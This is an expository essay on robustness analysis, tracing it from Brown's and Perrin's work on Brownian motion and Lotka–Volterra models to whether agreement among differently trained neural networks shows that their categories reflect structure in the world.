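# What agreement among different artificial learners can show: robustness analysis and its limits

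## The idea that independent methods should agree on what is real

Robustness analysis is the practice of checking whether a result persists when the means of obtaining it change, and inferring from the pattern what produces the result. People reason this way in everyday life when several witnesses describe the same event. If nobody coached or bribed them and they did not copy one another, the event very probably took place. Coko remarks in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that it would be an odd coincidence for all of them to invent the same story. Scientists do much the same when they look at a specimen through a second kind of microscope, or rerun a calculation with different simplifying assumptions. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) defines something as robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are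 at least partly independent of one another. The definition comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who built on the work of the biologist Richard Levins.

Philosophers writing about this idea often use the terms "result" and "means of detection". Schupbach deliberately keeps both broad in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. A result can be an observation, a measurement, a prediction or a theorem. A means of detection is any procedure that can yield the result, such as an experiment, an instrument, one of the senses, a mathematical model or a computer simulation. A trained artificial neural network can also be one. Schupbach's leading example is the discovery of Brownian motion, which is a good introduction because physicists now know what causes the motion.

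### Brown's moving particles

In June 1827 the British botanist Robert Brown put pollen of *Clarkia pulchella*, a North American wildflower, into water and looked at it through a single small lens that magnified about 370 times. He wanted to find out how pollen fertilises a plant, and hoped to follow the particles inside the grains on their way. The particles were jiggling about. (Many retellings have the pollen grains themselves moving. Pearle, Collett and colleagues (2010), in *What Brown saw and you can too*, calculate that a whole grain drifts about 0.07 micrometres in a second, roughly a third of the smallest shift that such a lens makes visible. Brown was watching tiny bodies of starch and fat from inside the grains.)

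This motion is the result, and each new preparation Brown put under his lens is a means of detecting it. *A brief account of microscopical observations* (1828) reports the preparations in the order he tried them. Brown first satisfied himself that neither currents in the water nor its evaporation moved the particles, and concluded that the motion "belonged to the particle itself". This conclusion was mistaken but reasonable, since he had examined only one species of pollen.

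The motion might have been peculiar to *Clarkia*, so Brown examined its relatives and then plants from many other families, and found moving particles in every one. Pollen from specimens kept in a herbarium for twenty years, and in some cases for a century, also contained moving particles, which suggested that the motion was not a sign of life. By then Brown suspected that the particles were a mark of male sexual matter, so he looked for them in mosses and horsetails, whose sexual organs botanists still disputed. When he accidentally crushed some horsetail seeds, the number of moving particles rose sharply. He also found the particles in other parts of the mosses after bruising them, and gave up the idea of using them to identify male organs.

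He next turned to the naturalist Buffon's theory that all living matter consists of elementary organic molecules. Every animal and vegetable tissue he tried, living or dead, contained the particles, as the theory required. But so did coal and a piece of fossil wood that had turned to silica, and he then began to doubt that the particles had anything to do with organic matter. He also found them in crushed window glass, where a vital force was very unlikely to be the cause. He went on to test rocks of all ages, a fragment of the Sphinx, meteorites, nickel and arsenic, and found the moving particles in every mineral he could grind finely enough to stay suspended in water for a while.

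Other writers proposed that the particles moved because they attracted and repelled one another, or because evaporation stirred the drop. Brown's *Additional Remarks on Active Molecules* (1829) describes an experiment that counted against both explanations. He shook water containing particles together with almond oil, which broke the water into droplets as small as a two-thousandth of an inch across, some with only one particle inside. The oil nearly stopped evaporation, so a droplet that would have evaporated in under a minute in open air lasted more than an hour. The particles kept moving as before, including those with no neighbour to attract or repel them.

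Physicists later tested the effect of the surroundings on the motion. *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) summarises the work of Louis Georges Gouy, who in 1888 compared the motion at night in the country with the motion by day near a street full of heavy vehicles. He also gave the liquid plenty of time to reach an even temperature, cut the light to a thousandth of its strength, and changed the light's colour. None of this had any appreciable effect, but the motion was livelier with smaller particles and in less viscous fluids.

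In *Atoms* (1913, English translation 1916), the French physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the agitation must be due to movements within the fluid, because it comes neither from the particles nor from anything outside the liquid. He took the wording from Christian Wiener, who had reached the same conclusion in 1863. Molecules of the fluid strike each particle from every side, and the blows do not quite cancel. The imbalance is negligible for a large body, but it pushes a small one around. Albert Einstein had worked out a quantitative theory of this in 1905.

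Schupbach points out that the inference used both kinds of finding. The material, the container and the lighting made no difference, which counted against explanations that depended on them. Particle size did make a difference, in the way one would expect if something in the fluid were pushing the particles.

Another result in Brown's paper looked nearly as robust but was an artefact. The smallest particles appeared to him to be spheres of much the same size, between 1/20,000 and 1/15,000 of an inch (1.3 to 1.7 micrometres) across, whatever material he crushed, including pollen, glass and granite. Pearle and colleagues attribute this agreement to the lens. Light spreads as it passes through a small lens, so any object below a certain size appears as a blurred disc of one fixed width. They built a microscope around a glass bead with nearly the focal length of Brown's lens, and plastic spheres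 one micrometre wide appeared about two micrometres wide through it. Brown had varied the material dozens of times but deliberately kept the same lens, so that his statements would be consistent and other people could check them. While the paper was at the printer's, the optician George Dollond examined one of the specimens through a different microscope and measured the smallest particles at no more than 1/30,000 of an inch, which Brown reported in a footnote. A year later, Brown wrote that he was even less satisfied than before that the sizes were uniform.

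Philosophers know Perrin better for his argument from Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. The theory of gases rested on too many assumptions to convince everybody, and it had given only rough values for the number, between 40 and 120 × 10²² according to Perrin's Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926). *Atoms* lists thirteen values, derived from phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, Brownian motion, the glow of hot bodies and radioactivity, and all of them fall between 60 and 75 × 10²². (The modern value is 60.2 × 10²², so most were a little high.) Perrin thought this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Why it should do so is still disputed. Coko reviews nine philosophers' readings of the argument, several of which contradict each other, and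 *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) argues that the usual account distorts both the work and its significance.

### From experiments to learners

In this report, a learner is a system that gets better at a task by training on data. Nearly all current learners are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations containing a great many adjustable numbers, which start at random values. During training, the network produces an output for an example, a formula scores the output, and a procedure slightly changes each adjustable number in the direction that would have improved the score. This process repeats, often for billions of examples.

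This report describes a learner by four features. Its sensor is the channel through which it receives data about the world, such as images, text, sound or depth readings. Its objective is the quantity it is trained to improve. Its architecture is the layout of its operations, which determines which parts of an input can affect one another and how. Its training data are the particular examples it was trained on.

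Between input and output, the network turns each input into a list of numbers, commonly several hundred or several thousand, which is its representation of the input. These numbers can be treated as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 768 fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but where we can calculate distances in the same way. Inputs that have similar effects on the network's later operations tend to be near each other, and a cluster of nearby points amounts to a grouping of inputs.

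Suppose somebody trains four networks and tests them on the same eight things: a dog, a horse, a cow, a duck, a car, a bus, a bicycle and a boat. Two of the networks receive photographs, one receives written descriptions and one receives sound recordings.

| Network | Sensor | Objective | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Images | Name the object as human labellers named it | Convolutional: the same small filters run over every part of the image | Photographs with labels |
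| B | Images | Give two crops of one photograph similar representations, and crops of different photographs dissimilar ones | Transformer: every part of the input can affect every other part | The same photographs without labels |
| C | Text | Predict the next word | Transformer | Books and web pages |
| D | Sound | Fill in stretches missing from a recording | Recurrent: the network works through the recording step by step and carries a running summary | Soundtracks of online videos |

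Suppose also that in all four networks the animals form one cluster and the vehicles another. In the terms used for Brown's case, the grouping is the result and the four networks are the means of detection. Luck is a poor explanation for this agreement, because there are 35 ways to divide eight things into two groups of four. If each network picked a division independently and at random, all four would pick the same one about once in 43,000 trials.

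Something other than luck therefore explains the agreement, and the question is whether the explanation lies in the world. Animals and vehicles differ in ways that don't depend on any observer. Animals grow, breathe and descend from other animals, and such differences plausibly leave traces in light, in sound and in what people write. A natural category is a grouping that is due to structure in the world rather than to the peculiarities of those who use it. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, makes a similar but much broader claim about capable networks in general. Agreement matters less for dogs and buses, because we can check those categories in many other ways. It matters more when networks produce a grouping that nobody has established independently, such as a new division among cell types or whale calls, because their agreement might then be most of the evidence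 for it.

Three difficulties stand in the way of a simple yes: shared confounds, variations that are not independent, and the choice of a similarity measure.

A shared confound is a feature common to all the learners that would make them agree even if the world did not contain the category. Brown's lens was a shared confound in his estimates of size. In the example, photographers tend to photograph animals on grass and vehicles on tarmac, so A and B could form their clusters from the backgrounds alone. Network C has no access to the backgrounds, so they cannot explain its clusters. But people wrote the text, took the photographs, supplied the labels and chose which videos to post, and these people already sorted the world into animals and vehicles. That habit could have shaped all four sets of training data.

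The variations may also be less independent than the number of networks suggests. A and B learned from the same photographs, and B and C have the same type of architecture. One could train forty more copies of A from different random starting values and report agreement among forty-four networks, but the extra copies would rule out only a fluke of A's starting values. Similarly, after ten kinds of pollen, an eleventh added little to Brown's evidence, whereas the window glass refuted a theory. Wimsatt, quoted by Houkes and colleagues, uses "illusory robustness" for the error of assuming on thin evidence that methods are independent and so giving their agreement too much weight.

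The remaining difficulty is that representations cannot be compared by eye, in the way that Brown could compare the motion of crushed glass dust with that of the contents of pollen. Network A may produce 512 numbers for each input and C 4,096, and the first number in A's list has no particular relation to the first in C's. A researcher needs a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike the two sets of representations are. Different rules can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of networks. Suppose that A puts the duck at the edge of the animal cluster and the boat at the edge of the vehicle cluster, so that each is the other's nearest neighbour, since both usually appear on water. In C the duck's nearest neighbour is the cow and the boat's is the bus. A rule that compares nearest neighbours will count the duck and the boat, a quarter of the items, as disagreements. A rule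 that compares all the distances at once may be barely affected by them, because the two large clusters are arranged in much the same way in both networks.

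## Stating the claim and listing what else could explain agreement

When all four networks in the example separate animals from vehicles, a researcher could draw at least four conclusions, each needing more evidence than the one before. Writers often move between these conclusions without saying so.

| Claim | What it means for animals and vehicles | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | Things that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the others | A sound similarity measure scores the networks no higher than chance |
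| Shared statistics | The networks have picked up the same facts about what tends to occur with what | The networks make incompatible predictions about what occurs together |
| Stability | Any learner within a stated range of sensors, objectives, architectures and data would form the grouping | A learner inside the range does well without it |
| World structure | Animals and vehicles would differ in these ways even if nobody had ever sorted them | The grouping turns out to come from the learners, or from the people who supplied the data |

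The claims are not strictly nested, since a category could be part of the world's structure without any learner having found it. Dragons show how much the claims differ. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that a network trained on English places "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", that a network trained on Portuguese does the same with the Portuguese words, and that image networks do so with pictures. So networks can share both a representation of dragons and the statistics of dragon stories, and any learner trained on enough human fiction may well form the category, even though dragons do not exist.

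The stability claim is incomplete until it specifies the range of learners it covers. "Image networks trained on web photographs" is a narrow range, and "anything that has to predict its surroundings" is a very broad one. Ramidi and Scharp also distinguish the claim that networks are becoming more alike over time from the claim that what they share is becoming more accurate, and either could be true without the other.

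### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data with different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows on the wall. The training data are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover what casts them. The main evidence was that larger and more capable image and text networks had more similar representations, although the similarity score between the two types reached only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match.

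A derivation explains what "statistical model" means here. Huh and colleagues imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A sensor turns each event into an observation, and it does so one-to-one: the same event always gives the same observation, and different events always give different ones. They then consider contrastive learners, which receive pairs of observations and learn to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best possible learner of this type gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to the pair's pointwise mutual information:

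PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together, while P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of finding each on its own. Suppose that dogs, horses and cars each make up a tenth of all events. If dogs and horses occurred independently, the probability of the pair would be a hundredth. If it is four hundredths instead, the ratio is 4 and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.39. If dogs and cars occur together only a quarter as often as chance would predict, their PMI is about −1.39. Because the sensors are one-to-one, photographs of dogs and horses occur together exactly as often as dogs and horses do, and so do the words for them. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

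This establishes the shared-statistics claim for an idealised world. Real data can break the one-to-one condition. If a caption writer uses "animal" for both dogs and horses, a learner that reads only those captions cannot tell the two apart. Huh and colleagues ask whether language could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or whether a picture could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases two learners will agree only up to a limit, which depends on how much information their inputs share. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a system that only keeps a car in its lane may get by on shortcuts. With that restriction, the hypothesis includes a stability claim whose range is general-purpose learners.

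Whether the hypothesis also includes a claim about the structure of the world depends on the passage. In setting up their derivation, Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only an index for observations, with no further physical meaning. The "reality" in the hypothesis would then be the pattern in which observations occur. Elsewhere they write of "ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave", and they relate their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a weaker and a stronger reading along these lines and argue that agreement alone does not support the stronger one.

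Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also have a bias towards simple solutions, which gets stronger as they grow. This bias is a property of the learners, so if it explains most of the convergence, networks could agree because they all simplify in the same way, whether or not the world is simple in that way.

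### Natural abstractions and natural latents

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. In a box of gas, for example, chaotic collisions among a vast number of molecules soon wipe out all information about their individual positions and speeds, leaving only a few quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The second, human-compatibility, is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this sort. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

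Agreement among networks is direct evidence only for convergence. Abstractability doesn't involve learners, and Wentworth proposed testing it by simulating a system in detail and calculating how much of the information in one region helps to predict a distant one. According to a summary in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an early result showed that two distant regions of a randomly wired network, with 110 variables each, were related through only about 3 to 10 dimensions. The summary adds that this is little help with human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. But the result is evidence about structure that doesn't depend on agreement, and the case for a natural category is stronger with both kinds of evidence.

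Other comments on the post dispute convergence. One distinguishes a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that short summaries work, from a "unique" one, that there is a single right set of them. It cites competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness. Another describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep course between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators found maps drawn from above very hard to follow. People in the same environment had formed different concepts because they had different tools.

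The reply in the thread is that minds need not use every natural abstraction. People on an equatorial island, for example, may never form the concept of snow. The claim is that natural abstractions have gaps between them, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. A learner that lacks a category is therefore no counterexample to this version of the claim, which is tested by checking whether learners that have something like the category have the same one.

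*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from any mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer such an account in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a model of the same environment. A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents even if they make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

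The answer uses two conditions. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant over the two parts if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone also determines it. A natural latent is one that meets both conditions.

Suppose a mint makes two types of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Somebody picks a coin without knowing its type and flips it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. Monday's flips help to predict Tuesday's only by revealing the type. Once you know the type, they add nothing, so the type mediates between the two days' flips. You can also identify the type almost with certainty from either day's flips alone, so the type is very nearly redundant. The type is therefore an approximate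 natural latent.

The translation theorem has three premises: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, they divide the observations in the same way, and each one's latent mediates between the two parts. Under these premises, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Suppose her latent is the coin's type. Because Bob's latent mediates, it must account for everything that Monday's and Tuesday's flips have in common. Each day's flips reveal the type, so Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use the complete record of either Monday's or Tuesday's flips as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if her latent follows from either day alone, which is the redundancy condition. If she had chosen "the type, plus the result of Monday's first flip", her latent would still mediate,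 but a Bob who used only the type could not reconstruct it.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. The second 1,000 flips nearly always have the same majority. The majority is in real doubt only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

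A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts obey some strict constraint and are otherwise independent. Temperature is close to an exact natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. Every portion of the gas has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the molecules in one portion are almost independent of those in a distant one.

The theorem supports a claim of stability across all agents that make the same predictions and use a latent that mediates. It is less clear that trained networks meet these conditions. Network A receives pixels and network C receives words, so they don't predict the same observations unless somebody defines a shared set, and nothing forces a network's representation to mediate. The theorem also concerns what one agent can translate, and Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument about what agents will learn. They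 expect a system with a bottleneck somewhere in its processing to favour natural latents, because no mediator contains less information than a natural latent.

Moreover, a natural latent belongs to a probability distribution, which may represent the world poorly. In the example, you can tell from either of two background patches in the same photograph whether the ground is grass or tarmac. Once you know that, you can learn little more about one patch from the other. The type of ground is thus roughly a natural latent of the photographs. If a network's "animal" cluster is really a grass cluster, a second network trained on the same photographs could translate it very well, even though the photographers produced the pairing of animals with grass.

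### Agreement from similar pressures

The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains agreement more cautiously, by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved much the same shape, because they all had to move fast through water without wasting energy. The shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks even though they hunt in the same seas. The essay's hypothesis is that learners likewise arrive at the same categories when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and may stop agreeing when the architecture or the training changes.

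Some of these pressures apply very widely. Computation always uses resources, so every learner gains from compressing what it knows. An apple described atom by atom has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers for its position and momentum are often enough. Learners' environments overlap to different degrees. The same physics applies to all of them, but only some deal with objects of about a metre and a kilogram, and only some learn from human language. The essay therefore predicts that visiting aliens would have arithmetic and some notion of a solid object, but would acquire the concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they studied people.

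The essay's main case is image classification. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about apples in normal photographs, but changes that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The agreement is much deeper in networks that have to classify an image consistently at several resolutions. These networks misclassify an elephant as a dinosaur only when the image changes in ways that people also find dinosaur-like, such as green skin and spikes. The human-like category therefore depended on the requirement to classify consistently across resolutions.

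One commenter on the essay replies that the pressures needed for convergence, which are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. If convergence required much more than this, the commenter would no longer find the hypothesis interesting. The commenter also objects that the essay does not make clear how features of the world differ from the categories that all similarly pressured learners use.

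This disagreement is about the range of learners in the stability claim. If prediction and economy are enough, the range includes almost any learner, and it is hard to see what except structure in the world could explain such wide agreement. The toaster case is evidence that they are not enough, because ordinary classifiers face both pressures and still learn a category that differs from the human one. A defender could answer that a network fooled by faint noise has not yet learned to predict well. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test unless someone specifies in advance how good the predictions must be.

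A second exchange in the comments is about what makes something a grouping. Colours that form a tight cluster in one system of coordinates can be scattered in another, so natural clusters seem to need a natural choice of coordinates. Learners might therefore agree only because they use similar coordinates. Another commenter answers with a plot of dots that come from two sources and have been smoothly warped until no clusters remain. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, and any one-to-one change of coordinates preserves that fact.

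### Why a similarity score does not establish realism

Which description is shortest also depends on the language it is written in, as Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue" shows. In Ramidi and Scharp's version, an object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds first observed after 2050 to be green. "Grue" needs a two-part definition in our language, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need one for "green". If all learners find "green" the simpler category, they will agree about emeralds, but that agreement alone does not show that "green" fits the world better.

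Huh and colleagues compare networks by the similarities that each assigns to pairs of inputs, and their contrastive learners converge on a statistic of which data occur together. *Reality and Practice*, a paper presented in 2026, accepts all this but makes a related objection, that the mathematics does not require the Platonic picture. It instead proposes a reading based on Wittgenstein's later work, in which categories are useful compressions, human practice under physical constraints connects vision with language, and the agreement we see now is a snapshot of a practice that keeps changing.

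Landau and Keren apply a problem from the philosophy of mind that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a network enters a certain internal state when it receives a photograph of a dog, and sometimes also when it receives a badly lit photograph of a horse. The state correlates with dogs, with dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, and with a certain pattern of light, and correlation alone does not determine which of these it represents. A second network with the same correlations has the same ambiguity, so a high similarity score between the two does not remove it. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the network does with the state.

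These arguments work against inferring the structure of the world directly from a similarity score. They have less force against robustness analysis, which also uses the conditions under which agreement fails. Ramidi and Scharp dispute the claim that shared categories belong to *fundamental* reality, but a category can be natural without being fundamental, and hardly anybody thinks that dogs are fundamental. In Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation, things occur together in people's experience of the world, and the same patterns then appear in texts, pictures and recordings. The world contributes to the agreement in this explanation, but only through human experience.

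Researchers can compare networks with something already established, as well as with each other. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues use astronomical data for this in *The Platonic Universe*, because astronomers already have physical parameters that describe galaxies compactly and do not depend on the type of observation. If networks are converging on reality, their representations should increasingly reflect those parameters.

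### What a natural kind has to be

Philosophers call natural categories natural kinds. They broadly agree that protons form one and that animals born on a Tuesday do not, but they disagree about why. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, calls a view realist if it implies that some facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on minds. For her, this means that the definition of a natural kind must not refer to us, which rules out defining natural kinds as "groupings that help us to reach our goals". Whatever makes the definition correct must not be a fact about us either, such as our habit of sorting things in a certain way.

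Franklin-Hall's main objection to realism is that it makes scientific success look like luck. Scientists arrive at their categories partly through curiosity and practical interests. If natural kinds owe nothing to those interests, there is no obvious reason why scientists' categories should match them. Success in prediction doesn't select the right categories either. Franklin-Hall imagines one scientist who wants to explain every detail of every individual and another who cares only about the coarsest patterns. They would use very different categories, and each would succeed by their own standards. The same problem arises for artificial learners, since a network's success on its objective shows only that its categories suit that objective.

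Usefulness to us is also a poor definition, because if people's only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a geranium, those four objects would become a natural kind. Franklin-Hall instead counts a category as natural if it serves well both actual inquirers and a wide range of others whose cognitive capacities and aims in seeking knowledge differ somewhat from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks, because inquirers from many starting points end up passing through them.

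Two features of the universe make bottlenecks possible. First, properties come in clusters, so inquirers interested in different properties of an animal will often pick out the same species. Second, some things play a part in many processes. Neurons help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so inquirers with quite different questions would need that category. But some features of the immune system, and some patterns of tooth wear, can be more alike across species than within one, so inquirers who cared only about those would need other categories. Franklin-Hall also assumes that we can set aside artificial properties such as "grue", and admits that this is notoriously hard to justify.

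To call a category a bottleneck is to claim that it is stable across a range of inquirers. Learners with different objectives, sensors and architectures are a fair stand-in for inquirers with different aims and capacities, so their agreement is good evidence that a category is a bottleneck. This agreement does not establish realism in the traditional sense. Franklin-Hall classes her own account as anti-realist because the range of inquirers is ultimately relative to us. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues more generally that if human interests are central to what makes something a kind, the result fits conventionalism about kinds and not traditional realism.

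The most defensible target hypothesis, the explanation that agreement is supposed to support, is therefore stronger than stability alone but weaker than full realism. It is that a category is stable across a stated range of learners *because* of some identifiable structure in the world, such as a cluster of properties with a common cause. For the category of animals, that structure would include common descent and the bodily processes all animals share. This hypothesis leaves open whether the category is fundamental and whether every possible mind would use it.

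### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is any other account of why the learners agree. Several can be true at once, and some are compatible with the weaker claims in the table.

1. Shared data. The learners may have trained on the same examples, or on different examples with the same bias. Networks A and B both saw the photographs with grass under the animals. They could share a representation, and even the same statistics, but these would be the statistics of one collection of photographs.

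2. Shared objective. An objective can impose a form on representations whatever the data contain. Ramidi and Scharp note that contrastive objectives spread representations out over a sphere, which may make separately trained networks easier to match. Network A's objective was to reproduce the names that people had given to objects, so it had a direct incentive to learn human groupings.

3. Shared architecture. Networks built from similar operations may prefer the same simple solutions. Huh and colleagues add that a design's success depends partly on whether it suits the available hardware, which reduces the variety of networks that anyone can compare.

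4. Human selection of what is recorded. Ordinary cameras capture light with wavelengths of roughly 380 to 780 nanometres because that is what human eyes detect, and sound formats suit human ears. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about. This rival can survive a change to entirely separate data and a different sensor. Ramidi and Scharp extend the worry to the fact that all the data come from Earth. That is a weaker objection, because a category found only on Earth can still be due to structure in the world.

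5. An artefact of measurement. The similarity measure may create the agreement, as Brown's lens created spheres of uniform size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures are confounded by the size of the networks, and according to a summary by the Brbić Lab, most of the apparent global convergence disappears after a correction, while agreement about near neighbours remains. An artefact of this kind undermines even the claim that the learners share a representation.

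6. Chance. Luck is a poor explanation when all four networks divide the eight things in the same way, but two networks that chose their divisions at random would agree once in 35 trials. A researcher who compares two networks on 35 different sets of eight things should expect about one perfect match by luck. Trying many layers or similarity measures and reporting only the best result creates the same problem.

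## Whether trained networks work as instruments or as models

Brown's preparations and Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number were observations, and each one added new information about the world. Most philosophical work on robustness since the 1960s instead concerns agreement among theoretical models, which scientists can compare without observing anything. The two kinds of agreement need different defences, so anyone who argues from agreement among networks has to decide which kind it is. A trained network resembles an instrument in some respects and a model in others.

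### Truth from false models

The modelling tradition starts with Levins's 1966 article *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every population model contains simplifications that its makers know to be false, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, the modeller has a "robust theorem" that depends little on the details of any one model. Levins summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", which became a shibboleth for advocates of the method, according to *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021).

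Later writers usually illustrate the idea with the Volterra principle. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. His model, which Alfred Lotka also found, has two equations:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m, while a measures how efficiently predators catch prey and b how many new predators each catch produces. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, averaging m/(ab) prey and r/a predators over a cycle. With r = 1, a = 0.02, b = 0.1 and m = 0.4, there are on average 200 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills both species at an extra rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.6. The average number of predators falls to 40, but the average number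 of prey rises to 300. Fishing acts like the poison, so a pause in fishing should favour the predators.

The model assumes that the prey have unlimited food and nowhere to hide, and that predators are never full. Modellers have since derived the same result from models that limit the number of prey, include cover for them, or use other formulas for the predators' catch. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman (2008) obtained it from a simulation of individual animals instead of population equations. All these models assume negative coupling, meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators.

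Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such comparisons add no evidence about the world. A record of fish catches supports a prediction equally well whether one model makes it or ten do. The competing models are also not logically independent, because if one is exactly right, the others are wrong. In a passage that Houkes and colleagues quote, Orzack and Sober warn that robustness may reflect "something common among the frameworks" and nothing about the world. The inference would be safe if the modeller knew that one of the models was correct, because a result they all share would then have to be true, but a modeller who knew that would have much less need of robustness analysis.

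Weisberg replied with a four-step procedure in a 2006 paper, also called *Robustness Analysis*. The modeller first looks for a result common to a diverse group of models, and second for a structure those models share. Third, the modeller states that, other things being equal, the result will occur if this structure is present. Finally, the modeller varies the conditions to find out where this conditional fails. The conclusion is therefore that poison increases prey wherever two species are negatively coupled and nothing else interferes. Biologists still have to check whether a particular pair of species, such as one in the Adriatic, is negatively coupled.

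Observation also enters earlier in Weisberg's account, because scientists already have grounds for trusting that the mathematical framework can represent populations. He calls this "low-level confirmation". Harris finds the notion too unclear to settle what support the conditional has.

### Which assumptions to vary

The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni gave a more specific defence in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. One of their examples, from geographical economics, is the result that firms cluster when transport is cheap, market power is strong and large-scale production saves money. To derive it, the modeller needs a formula for transport costs. In some models the cost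 rises in a straight line with distance, and in others part of the cargo "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Both formulas include the realistic claim that longer journeys cost more, but each adds a different falsehood. If firms cluster under both formulas, the result probably does not depend on either falsehood.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, add that two such falsehoods count as independent if nobody has a prior reason to expect them to affect the result similarly. They agree with Orzack and Sober that robustness analysis produces no new data. It improves the inference from assumptions to conclusion, but this is useful only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

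Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova doubted even this in *Buyer Beware* (2011). They argued that some false assumptions always remain, and that the result may depend on them. Henry Horn, for example, tested whether the results of his forest succession model depended on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions in place. Modellers also share a standard set of techniques, and may choose the ones that produce the theorem they want. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova would therefore use robustness analysis to find hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

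Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that every model contains idealisations, and that if a single falsehood disqualified a model, one with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They concede that checking one assumption is not enough, and that robustness analysis cannot help a field that never questions its core assumptions. On selection, they expect rival modellers to try to break a result, but rivals do not always do so. Houkes and Vaesen argued in 2012, as Houkes and colleagues recount, that an individual-based model of predators and prey that failed to show Volterra's result was discarded in favour of a more sophisticated one that did. Agreement was then a condition for inclusion in the comparison, so it could hardly count as a finding.

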